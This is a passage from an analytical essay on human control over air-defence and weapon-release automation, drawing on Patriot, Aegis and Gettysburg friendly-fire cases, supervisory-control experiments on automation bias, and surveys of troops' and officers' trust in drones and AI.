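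| Tight | Only targets identified as hostile | Crews leave it alone and keep trying to identify it |
| Free | Anything not identified as friendly | Crews may fire |

The risk that "weapons free" poses to friendly aircraft depends on who is flying. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground during the 2003 invasion, so an unidentified aircraft over southern Iraq was almost certainly a friendly one with a fault or the wrong identification code. An unidentified aircraft over a city that enemy bombers attack every night would probably be hostile.

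In manual mode, an operator picks a target and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the system finds, classifies and recommends targets, but a person must approve each launch (human in the loop). In automatic mode, the system launches unless someone stops it (human on the loop).

A battery under a strict weapons control order can still be in a permissive firing mode. If its operators have selected automatic mode, a battery under "tight" will fire without human approval at whatever its software has labelled hostile. Because every status allows self-defence, a crew that believes a missile is coming at it may fire even under "hold". Both the order and the firing mode therefore depend on targets being identified correctly.

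### How Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx divide the work

The Patriot is a truck-mounted US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks everything in a sector of sky, and its computer classifies each object by speed, height and path. For identification friend or foe (IFF), the system also sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The operators sit in a windowless cabin and see the results as symbols on a screen. The Patriot's automatic firing mode is meant mainly for ballistic missiles.

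Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for cruisers and destroyers, lets officers write rules in advance that describe a threat by features such as speed, height and direction. According to public descriptions, it has four settings. In the most automated, called Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that matches the rules. In the other three, a person must act before a missile is launched, and the settings differ in how much of the preparation the system does. The crew can also block all launches with a switch. Some officers want to use the same arrangement for drones.

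Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. Its mount carries its own radars, and in automatic mode it searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit the target without an operator's help. In manual mode it recommends firing and waits for an operator to approve.

The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that all three systems follow fixed rules, unlike newer weapons whose software learns from data, so engineers can trace afterwards why a system fired. The fixed rules make accidents easier to explain, but they don't give an operator any extra time.

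### Seconds of warning

The Earth's curvature hides a low-flying missile from a ship until it is quite close. For heights in metres, a radar can see a target at a distance of roughly

*d* = 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres

where *h*₁ is the height of the radar and *h*₂ that of the target. A radar 15 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 kilometres away.

Suppose the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, using an interceptor that averages 800 metres per second. The interceptor needs about six seconds to travel that far. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the crew has about a minute to decide. At 900 metres per second, the crew has about 16 seconds, or less if it wants time for a second shot.

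ARI wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks people. An officer with 16 seconds to decide could meet that requirement for one missile, but if four arrive together and the officer spends five seconds on each, the last decision comes four seconds too late. Phalanx allows even less time, because a missile at 900 metres per second covers the gun's last 1.5 kilometres in under two seconds. ARI accepts this and would exempt time-critical defensive systems from its rule.

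Crews have to select automatic mode when they expect an attack, because once a missile appears there is too little time to choose a mode. They may leave it on for hours while friendly aircraft fly through the same airspace. Selecting automatic mode resembles opening a kill box, because a person approves a whole class of targets before knowing what will appear.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

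On the night of 22–23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the operators saw a missile symbol coming straight at them. The battery asked for identification and received no answer. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

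The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world rather than just the few Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power. The operators had trained to recognize generic threats, not false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it communicated with its headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

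A person made the decision to fire, so the battery was already using the mode with closer human control. Approval from headquarters, the next level of control, would have been slow with borrowed radios. The operators could have waited, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they could not know that, and if the system's classification had been correct, waiting might have killed them.

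On 2 April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crews had mistaken his jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to later public accounts, the battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. When what looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready. The officer apparently meant only to prepare to fire, but because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

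Semi-automatic mode, which gives operators closer control, was available at Karbala. In that mode, readying the launchers would not have fired any missiles, and the officers would have had slightly longer to question the track. They might still have accepted it. The operators who fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide whether to press the button, and they trusted the display. Laboratory experiments have found the same tendency to accept a machine's output, known as automation bias. However, the officers at Karbala seem not to have realized that readying the launchers was the last decision before firing.

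Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought an enemy was targeting him and destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that crews had operated the system largely automatically and had trained to trust its software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. The panel recommended more operator control in some situations, more reliable IFF and better links between batteries and the rest of the force.

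In the panel's figures, the Patriots' error rate looks very low or very high depending on what one counts. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 targets were friendly aircraft. If friends vastly outnumber enemies, even a very rare misclassification will produce a large share of the shots. A mode that suits a mass attack can therefore be a bad choice when attacks are rare.

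### Airliners over the Gulf and Tehran

People can also misread accurate information from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

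The airliner was transmitting a civilian code, but the ship's crew had identified it early on as an Iranian F-14 fighter after one operator reported a military code. That code probably came from another aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. As the airliner came closer, crew members called out that it was descending and speeding up, but the ship's recordings show that it kept climbing. It did not answer the Americans' radio warnings, and Captain Will Rogers authorized the launch.

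A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the mistake to stress, fixation on the task and operators unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. The design was also slightly to blame, because the displays did not show clearly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work this out during a gun battle by comparing successive height readings.

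The ship was already using the closest level of human control, since the most senior officer on board made the decision. His superior had approved the engagement on condition that he warn the aircraft first, but the superior knew only what the ship had told him. His approval therefore added as little protection as the company commander's answers did at Nasiriyah, where the controller kept asking the same misinformed officer. The frigate USS Sides, which was nearby and tracking the same aircraft, could have provided a better check. Its captain later said that he had judged the aircraft no threat.

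The system had the airliner's correct height, but whether automatic mode would have saved the airliner depends on the firing rules. If the rules had limited fire to diving attackers, the system would not have fired. It would have fired sooner than the captain did if the rules had covered any aircraft closing on the ship without answering.

In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian short-range air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed 176 people. According to Iran's official report, the unit had not realigned its system properly after moving, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's airport but appeared to be coming toward the city from another direction, and the operator mistook it for a cruise missile. The unit's rules provided for a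 closer level of human control, but the crew could not use it because the operator tried to contact the coordination centre and failed.

According to the report, his orders for that situation were not to fire, but he fired anyway. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, has criticized Iran's account for placing too much blame on the crew and too little on those who kept the airspace open to civilian flights that night. Both groups can be at fault. A rule against firing when the radio fails is hardest to obey when a crew thinks a missile is about to hit the capital, and closing the airspace would have protected the airliner even if the crew disobeyed.

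### Whether supervision still amounts to control

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) conclude that decades of automation have turned air-defence operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, whose role is "minimal but impossibly complex". They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and examined in detail the operators' role in four that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They dispute the view, held by most governments, that air-defence systems are unproblematic because people supervise them within strict limits.

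Bode and Watts call the remaining human control meaningless in two senses. Operators often cannot deliberate because the system is too fast and complicated. Each new automated function has also reduced what people expect of an operator, so human control has come to mean less over time. At least 89 armed forces use such systems, and Bode and Watts fear that these forces' practices are setting the standard for future weapons before diplomats have agreed on one.

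These weapons exist because people cannot stop a salvo of fast missiles by hand. If a ship's officers had to study each of four supersonic missiles, the first would hit before they finished. ARI's exemption rests on this argument, which is hard to refute in the case of Phalanx.

Exempting urgent threats from human approval works much less well for aircraft. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had waited, and the officers on the Vincennes had several minutes to decide. Patriot crews have roughly divided targets by type, using automatic mode for missiles and requiring human approval for aircraft. But the software labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and White's jet a ballistic missile, and the operator near Tehran thought the airliner was a cruise missile. Crews apply an exemption for urgent threats to what they believe is coming, so it will sometimes cover an aircraft.

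Bode and Watts are less convincing on whether human control has declined over time. They chose their four systems because of failures, so the cases cannot show how often supervision works. The crew of the Vincennes made every decision themselves, and they made one of the deadliest errors in the study. To show that control has declined, one would want to compare what operators noticed and refused in, say, 1985 and 2015, but nobody seems to have such records.

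Their practical test, which doesn't depend on that history, is whether an operator understands how the system works and where it is weak, knows enough about the situation, and can question the machine's output instead of trusting it. They propose writing these conditions into international law but warn that even rigorous training would not guarantee them. The conditions are too strict for the last two seconds before a missile hits, but they are a good way to assess a crew that had longer.

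### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

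The strike group had attacked the Houthis in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. People aboard the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When their systems showed the returning jets as "unknown", they identified the first one as a cruise missile. According to The Washington Times (2025), the investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly.

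Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly on the voyage and that the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead also had faults.

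The captain decided to fire, so a human was in the loop. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that he had little grasp of the situation. They also criticized people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on information from the ship's systems and for not speaking up. By Bode and Watts's test, the crew lacked all three things an operator needs. Sailors who did not know that the IFF had failed had little reason to distrust a missing reply.

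Requiring one more approval on the ship would not have changed much, since the captain's own team could not correct him. Asking the carrier might have helped, because it was recovering the jets at the time and was in contact with them. It is unclear from the published findings whether the captain had time for that call while he believed a cruise missile was inbound, but according to those findings, action at several levels could have prevented the shot.

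Supervision after the launch was no better. Although someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have stopped the second, but the third jet was in danger for longer. People who rely on a human "on the loop" assume that someone will recognize a mistake and say so at once, but nobody in this command post did, although they all heard the warning.

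The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses a lack of joint training, cohesion, and what the Navy calls "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates challenge mistakes. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. After discovering that the IFF problem affected other ships too, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. It has also begun 15 training initiatives. As with the strobes in Zabul, an investigation found a hidden fault that other crews had also been operating with.

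### Friendly fire in 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early in the US war with Iran. US Central Command reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. No official finding on the cause has followed.

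Several commentators first suspected that a Patriot system had shot down the US F-15s in Kuwait. *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, in New Lines Magazine, called this the general consensus and used the case to discuss Patriot's software. But people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Video suggests that the fighter fired from within visual range, which Newdick found bizarre (*Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*). If that is right, the pilot had a better view of the target than any Patriot operator gets, and a tier of closer human control would have added little except a call to someone who knew where the Americans were.

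That call may have been difficult. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* argues that each coalition member had its own picture of the airspace and could not share it fast enough. It says flatly that the shootdown was not operator error, but it is too early to rule that out. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots said on state television that their own raid into Kuwait had caused the confusion. They have an obvious interest in taking credit, though American officials also mentioned Iranian aircraft.

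A week after the Kuwaiti incident, an explosion in Bahrain injured 32 people. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone, but academic researchers concluded that an American-operated Patriot had probably fired the interceptor involved, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Bahrain later acknowledged that a Patriot missile was involved. A crew can identify a target correctly and still injure people on the ground, a risk that the weapons control status and firing mode largely leave out.

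On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary Central Command finding quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The Pentagon now intends to use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Iran's drones and missiles had again been in the air shortly before. The full investigation is still under way, so it is not yet known what kind of control the other crew was under or whether it could have checked the target first.

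Russian cases are more numerous and less well documented. *Russian air defense shot down its own $16 million Ka-52*, which summarizes a Forbes article, describes how a Russian team with a shoulder-fired missile brought down a helicopter that was hunting Ukrainian drones. Forbes counted at least seven helicopters lost this way since 2022 and suggested that the teams may be motivated by low pay and a bonus for every drone they shoot down. A shoulder-fired missile has no automatic mode, so the operator could probably have checked the target more closely before firing, but the bonus gave him a reason not to. In October 2026, Telegram channels claimed that a Russian fighter had mistaken a Mi-8 helicopter for a drone, on a night when Russia reported destroying 646 drones. Centrum.cz's *Ruský Su-35 měl nad Voroněží zničit vlastní Mi-8* reports that the defence ministry had neither confirmed nor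 denied the claim.

A fighter pilot over Poland made the opposite choice on 20 November 2026 and held his fire. He had permission to shoot down a target that had entered Polish airspace during a Russian attack on Ukraine, but he could not identify it, according to Militarnyi's *Gripen Did Not Shoot Down Russian Missile Over Poland* (2026). The target turned out to be a Russian missile. Poland was not at war, and the target could realistically have been an airliner, so his caution was reasonable given what he knew. If the missile had been heading for a Polish town, people could have died because he did not fire.

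## Experiments on supervisors and surveys of controllers and officers

In experiments, researchers give similar people the same simulated targets, vary how much the machine does by itself, and count the mistakes. Nobody can make that comparison with a real event, such as by rerunning the Patriot shootdown near Karbala with the battery in semi-automatic mode. The researchers also decide who gets which form of control, so commanders who save close control for the hardest attacks don't skew the results. In surveys, researchers ask controllers and officers which aircraft or weapons they would trust, which combat records seldom show.

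### Consent and exception

Researchers call the Patriot's semi-automatic mode management by consent, because the machine acts only after the operator approves. Its automatic mode is management by exception, because the machine acts unless the operator stops it in time.

The two arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose an operator supervising four armed drones is spending two minutes on a problem with one of them when another reaches its target. Under consent, the second drone circles and may miss its deadline, whereas under exception it fires, even if headquarters cancelled the target a minute ago and the operator has not read the message. Similarly, in close air support, a controller's silence prevents an attack under Type 2 control but not under Type 3.

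Engineers often place both arrangements on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan, whose drawings gave us "the loop", devised with William Verplank in 1978.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, a short list, or one suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves (consent) |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts (exception) |
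| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the operator always, on request, or when it sees fit |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator |

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared three levels of control among people supervising up to four simulated drones: manual control, consent, in which the machine waits for approval, and exception, in which it acts unless stopped. Cummings and Mitchell summarize the results in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Consent had significant advantages over manual control and produced the best performance and situation awareness. The results for exception were mixed, and a follow-up study found no difference. On this evidence, consent can be better than manual control, but it isn't clear that it is better than exception.

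### Four armed drones and one operator

Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with funding from Boeing. Their 12 participants were students, reserve officer cadets and serving military personnel. After up to two hours of training, each participant supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences in two half-hour sessions, one quiet and one busy. Unexpected events, such as a new threat or a change of orders, disrupted the plan seven times in the quiet session and 13 times in the busy one, where some came within a minute of each other.

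The researchers divided the participants into four groups of three. The manual group worked from a table of times and fired every weapon themselves. The timeline group also fired by hand but saw the schedule as a coloured chart. The advice group had the same chart, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. In the exception group, the computer showed a box that gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto, then armed and fired the weapons if the operator did not.

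During each session, headquarters cancelled some of the targets and announced this with a red message and a sound. The serious error was to let a drone destroy a cancelled target. Each participant had about two chances to make this error in the quiet session and three in the busy one. Together they made it once in the quiet session (roughly 4 percent of opportunities) and seven times in the busy one (roughly 19 percent), a statistically significant difference.

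The effect of the form of control is much less certain. The statistical test found no reliable difference in these errors between the groups (*p* = 0.878), although *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the fuller report, lists a greater number of them as a drawback of exception in its opening summary. The busy session produced only seven errors, and chance alone would give any particular group three or more of them about 24 percent of the time.

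The manual group also made more of these errors than the timeline and advice groups. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias in the exception group, because its members let the computer fire without checking the latest orders. They may be right, but automation bias can't explain why people who fired every weapon by hand also attacked cancelled targets. Those operators had presumably missed or forgotten the message. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, though acceptable for reconnaissance. Their error counts don't establish this, but it is a reasonable precaution.

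The workload results are also mixed. Participants felt busier and took longer to answer messages in the session with more disruptions. Their workload ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, but their response times did, and the manual group had less attention to spare than the timeline and advice groups. The exception group had fewer tasks and the best grasp of what was happening, but was no better at predicting what would happen next.

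Mitchell and colleagues recorded how long the drones spent waiting for attention. For 63 percent of that time in the quiet session, and 72 percent in the busy one, the drones were waiting because operators hadn't noticed that they needed attention. A faster way to approve an attack wouldn't help an operator who hasn't noticed that one is due. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell later estimated that lost awareness cuts the number of drones one person can handle by 36 percent, even under management by exception.

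The advice group did worst in the busy session. This result probably doesn't conflict with Ruff's finding in favour of consent, although Cummings and Mitchell present it as a conflict. The advice group's operators armed and fired by hand, and their computer never proposed a release for them to approve. Instead, it shaded periods on the chart that might become busy. The operators treated a doubtful warning about the next 15 minutes as seriously as a near-certain one about the next five, and then spent their time asking headquarters to postpone deadlines. The result is good evidence that a well-meant display can make supervision worse, but we can learn little from it about consent.

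How overloaded operators divided their attention also affected their performance. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four drones, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a dangerous area.

### When the computer's advice is wrong

A person who must approve every attack can still make a mistake by following the computer. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested this for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy wanted to redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to decide which missile to send, with as many as 128 possibly in the air for one strike.

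The participants were 64 engineering students working with pencil and paper. After about an hour and a half of training and a qualifying quiz, each chose a missile from a printed table twice, once with the computer's ranking marked on the table and once without. For half the students, the computer's top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because of a piece of intelligence that the computer could not take into account.

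Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, and across all trials their accuracy was about the same with or without it. But among the trials with a ranking, students made significantly more mistakes when the computer's top-ranked option was wrong (*p* = 0.024). Part of that increase may be because those students also had an extra fact to weigh, which made the question harder. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that the test doesn't prove the ranking caused the mistakes, but they were worried enough to leave the ranking out of the next prototype, in which the computer would list the missiles that could reach the target and a person would choose among them.

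Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots did better with a computer's advice than without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the facts without a recommendation.

Automation bias reduces the relative safety advantage of consent over exception. Suppose a machine proposes 100 attacks, of which five are mistaken, and the operator overlooks one proposal in ten but judges the rest correctly. Under consent, no mistaken attack goes ahead, but the operator's lapses hold up nine or ten good ones. Under exception, all 95 good attacks go ahead, along with an average of half a mistaken one. Now suppose the operator also accepts half of the mistaken proposals he or she reviews. On average, consent then allows 2.25 mistaken attacks and exception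 2.75. Consent still holds up as many good attacks, but it now prevents only about 18% of the mistaken attacks that exception would allow, instead of all of them.

Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, finds that interface design contributes to it even among highly trained users such as pilots. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a military setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make an operator more likely to rely on AI too much than no course at all. But most of these adults had never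 served, and soldiers train on the particular system they use.

### Whether troops trust drones

Surveys of the people who call in air strikes have mostly asked about the aircraft rather than the type of control. In the best-known survey, which began a long argument, the political scientists Macdonald and Schneider (2018, *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*) questioned about 450 US controllers and joint fires observers from 2014 to early 2015. Respondents read about hypothetical air strikes and said whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone. Macdonald and Schneider had first published their main findings in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2017, as *Why Troops Don't Trust Drones*.

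In scenarios that were very dangerous for both the aircrew and the troops on the ground, 63 percent preferred a crewed aircraft, a figure often quoted as though it covered every situation. When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90 percent preferred one.

One reason respondents gave was that they wanted a pilot who shared some of the danger. Some pictured drone crews as coffee-drinking gamers with no feeling for the troops below. Respondents also spoke of the "warm fuzzy" feeling of having a pilot overhead, and controllers said in interviews that they would rather have one A-10 with a pilot in it than ten flown by remote control. Others worried that drone crews have sharp video of a small area but lack the wider view from a cockpit. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this the "soda straw" problem. It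 argues that better drones could remove many of the troops' concerns, whereas Schneider and Macdonald had written that building better drones would not solve the problem.

Preferring crewed aircraft is different from preferring closer control over weapon release. A human crew flies the Reaper, the main US armed drone, from a ground station, and needs the same "cleared hot" as an A-10 pilot before releasing its missiles. A controller could use Type 2 control with either aircraft. The survey therefore shows where respondents wanted the pilot to sit, but is much weaker evidence of whether they would want a person to approve each attack by a machine that chose its own targets.

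Askonas and Howard (2018) raised several objections in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*. Howard had directed both drones and crewed aircraft as a controller with the US Marines in Iraq. They suspected that most respondents were unfamiliar with armed drones, which were scarce outside special operations before about 2010. They also thought the argument from shared danger was backwards. One controller had told the researchers that frightened pilots stay away, which seems a good reason to want a pilot who is not in danger. They compared the A-10 question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would prefer one horse or ten horseless carriages.

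They counted one documented case of a drone hitting US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens of friendly-fire cases for crewed aircraft. They admitted the comparison was inexact because crewed aircraft were more numerous, and without the number of attacks by each we can't tell which was safer. They also argued that remote crews allow additional checks on a strike. But at least four groups of people had, by their own account, signed off on the attack in the one drone case, and several approvals had not helped in Zabul either.

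Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had set out to explain what controllers believed, and had taken no position on whether those beliefs were correct. They distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one for it. They had also tested the effect of experience. Respondents had used drones for an average of 20 percent of the attacks they controlled, and those above that average were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.308).

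The result for personal contact came closer to statistical significance. Controllers had met the crew beforehand for 12 percent of attacks by crewed aircraft and 6 percent of attacks by drones. Among controllers with more than the average contact with drone crews, the shares who preferred drones or had no preference doubled, though this too fell short of significance (*p* = 0.115). Unfamiliarity therefore remains a possible explanation, and Macdonald and Schneider accept that more experience might increase trust. They later published the research at length as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*.

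### The drone crews' figures

Two months later, drone pilots and other officers joined the debate with *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They argued that if trust means willingness to use a weapon, controllers had shown plenty of it in the war against Islamic State. The paper comes closest in this debate to a record of what controllers actually did.

In Sirte, Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", some within 25 metres of friendly forces. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 missiles and carried out about 40 percent of the coalition's strikes. On more than 1,500 occasions, drone crews also used lasers to guide weapons dropped by fighter jets. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of this to the weapons. A Hellfire missile has a small warhead, so a controller can use it against a gunman in an alley where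 a fighter jet's bomb would also kill the friendly troops next door.

The figure for Sirte doesn't contradict the survey as directly as they suggest. Suppose controllers in another city order 1,000 danger-close strikes and give 900 of them to crewed aircraft. Drones carry out the other 100, along with 43 strikes further from friendly troops. About 70 percent of the drones' strikes are then danger close, even though controllers chose crewed aircraft for nine out of ten danger-close strikes. To test the survey's finding, we would need to know which aircraft carried out each danger-close strike and which others were available at the time.

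The Manbij figure is better evidence because it gives the drones' share of all strikes. By the crews' figures for the whole region, Predators and Reapers flew about a third of the Air Force's sorties but made only about 7 percent of the strikes in 2015 and 9 percent in 2016. The crews' explanation is that drones carry fewer weapons and spend much of their time searching. Drones had helped to find or follow the target in 81 percent of strikes. I find this more convincing than a trust gap, although the figures could also mean that controllers preferred to use drones to look and fighters to shoot.

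Their criticisms of the survey's method are stronger. Some respondents were joint fires observers, who were stating a preference about a decision they never make. About half of the Marine Corps' controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, and might be expected to favour such aircraft. The researchers found respondents through other respondents (snowball sampling), which tends to collect people who know and agree with each other. They also did not record who belonged to special operations units, where experience with drones was concentrated.

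Most of these critics flew drones and had their own reputations to defend, but anyone can check their points. The survey is still decent evidence that many controllers were wary of drones in 2014, though it doesn't reliably show how many. The critics also suggest a reason for the wariness. According to Anderson and colleagues, since 2001 Predator crews had received less than 4 percent as much training time per flight hour as fighter crews. Controllers who distrusted Predator crews may have been reacting to their inexperience, in which case they would have had the same doubts about equally inexperienced crews in a cockpit.

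### Officers' trust in AI under different kinds of oversight

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, asked more directly about human control. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, from whom the United States will choose many of its generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), published in January, reports the results.

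Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much a human controlled it, how many civilians it killed and how many soldiers it saved. This design, called a conjoint experiment, allows a researcher to estimate how much each feature matters while the others vary. In another account of the survey, for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings.

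Officers trusted the technology most when a human and the machine shared control. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy. Trust in manual operation fell between the two and differed significantly from both, so more human control did not always mean more trust.

Autonomy had a modest effect on trust. Converted back to the original scale, the averages were about 3.7 and 3.4 out of 5, both on the trusting side of neutral. Raising civilian deaths from almost none to the highest level lowered trust by 0.31, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. Trust was higher for the most precise technology, at 0.70, and for technology under international or US regulation.

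Full autonomy reduced officers' trust most when the technology was used for strikes. They were more comfortable with AI that gathered intelligence or protected troops. One officer wanted "above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight."

Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions, such as how to act in a crisis. But the officers read about an "AI-enabled military technology" used by Army forces. The description covered its platform, precision and death toll, and nothing in it suggested advice to a president. The Modern War Institute version presents the same survey as being about machines on the battlefield, which seems the more natural reading. The survey is therefore more useful for questions about weapon release than for questions about strategic decisions.

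It is also unclear what the officers meant by trust. Lushenko defines it as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which combines the confidence and the trust that Macdonald and Schneider separate. The survey can't identify any officers who believe an autonomous weapon would work but would still refuse to use it, or who expect little of it but would use it if nothing else were available.

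Attitudes may also vary with age. In November 2023, Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 officer cadets at US universities, according to the Modern War Institute. The cadets trusted the technology more than the older officers did, and were more willing to accept it when it misidentified more targets if it contributed a great deal to the mission. They may become more cautious with experience, or they may keep this attitude as they are promoted.

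### Whom the public blames

Earlier experiments on delegation left it unclear whether commanders would hand decisions to machines to escape blame. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied how much of the work a human or a machine did, and measured how much respondents blamed a drone's operator for a mistake that killed civilians.

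Respondents blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous. Their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed, but what the researchers call interpersonal trust declined. An operator who worries about public anger therefore has a reason to let the machine decide. But Zwald and colleagues measured the public's reaction, not the operator's choice, and an operator has more to fear from a board of inquiry. Boards reprimanded officers at Ganjgal for inaction and faulted the captain of the Gettysburg for a decision he made himself. A board might treat an officer who had merely left a machine in automatic mode differently from how the public would.

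Officers might also want oversight because it spreads the blame. Lushenko found that respondents who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted the technology somewhat more, though the result was statistically weak. He suggests that approval from politicians might shield commanders when something goes wrong. If so, some of the demand for oversight comes from wanting protection from blame, which an extra signature would provide whether or not the person signing could see the target.

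### Stated wishes and actual choices

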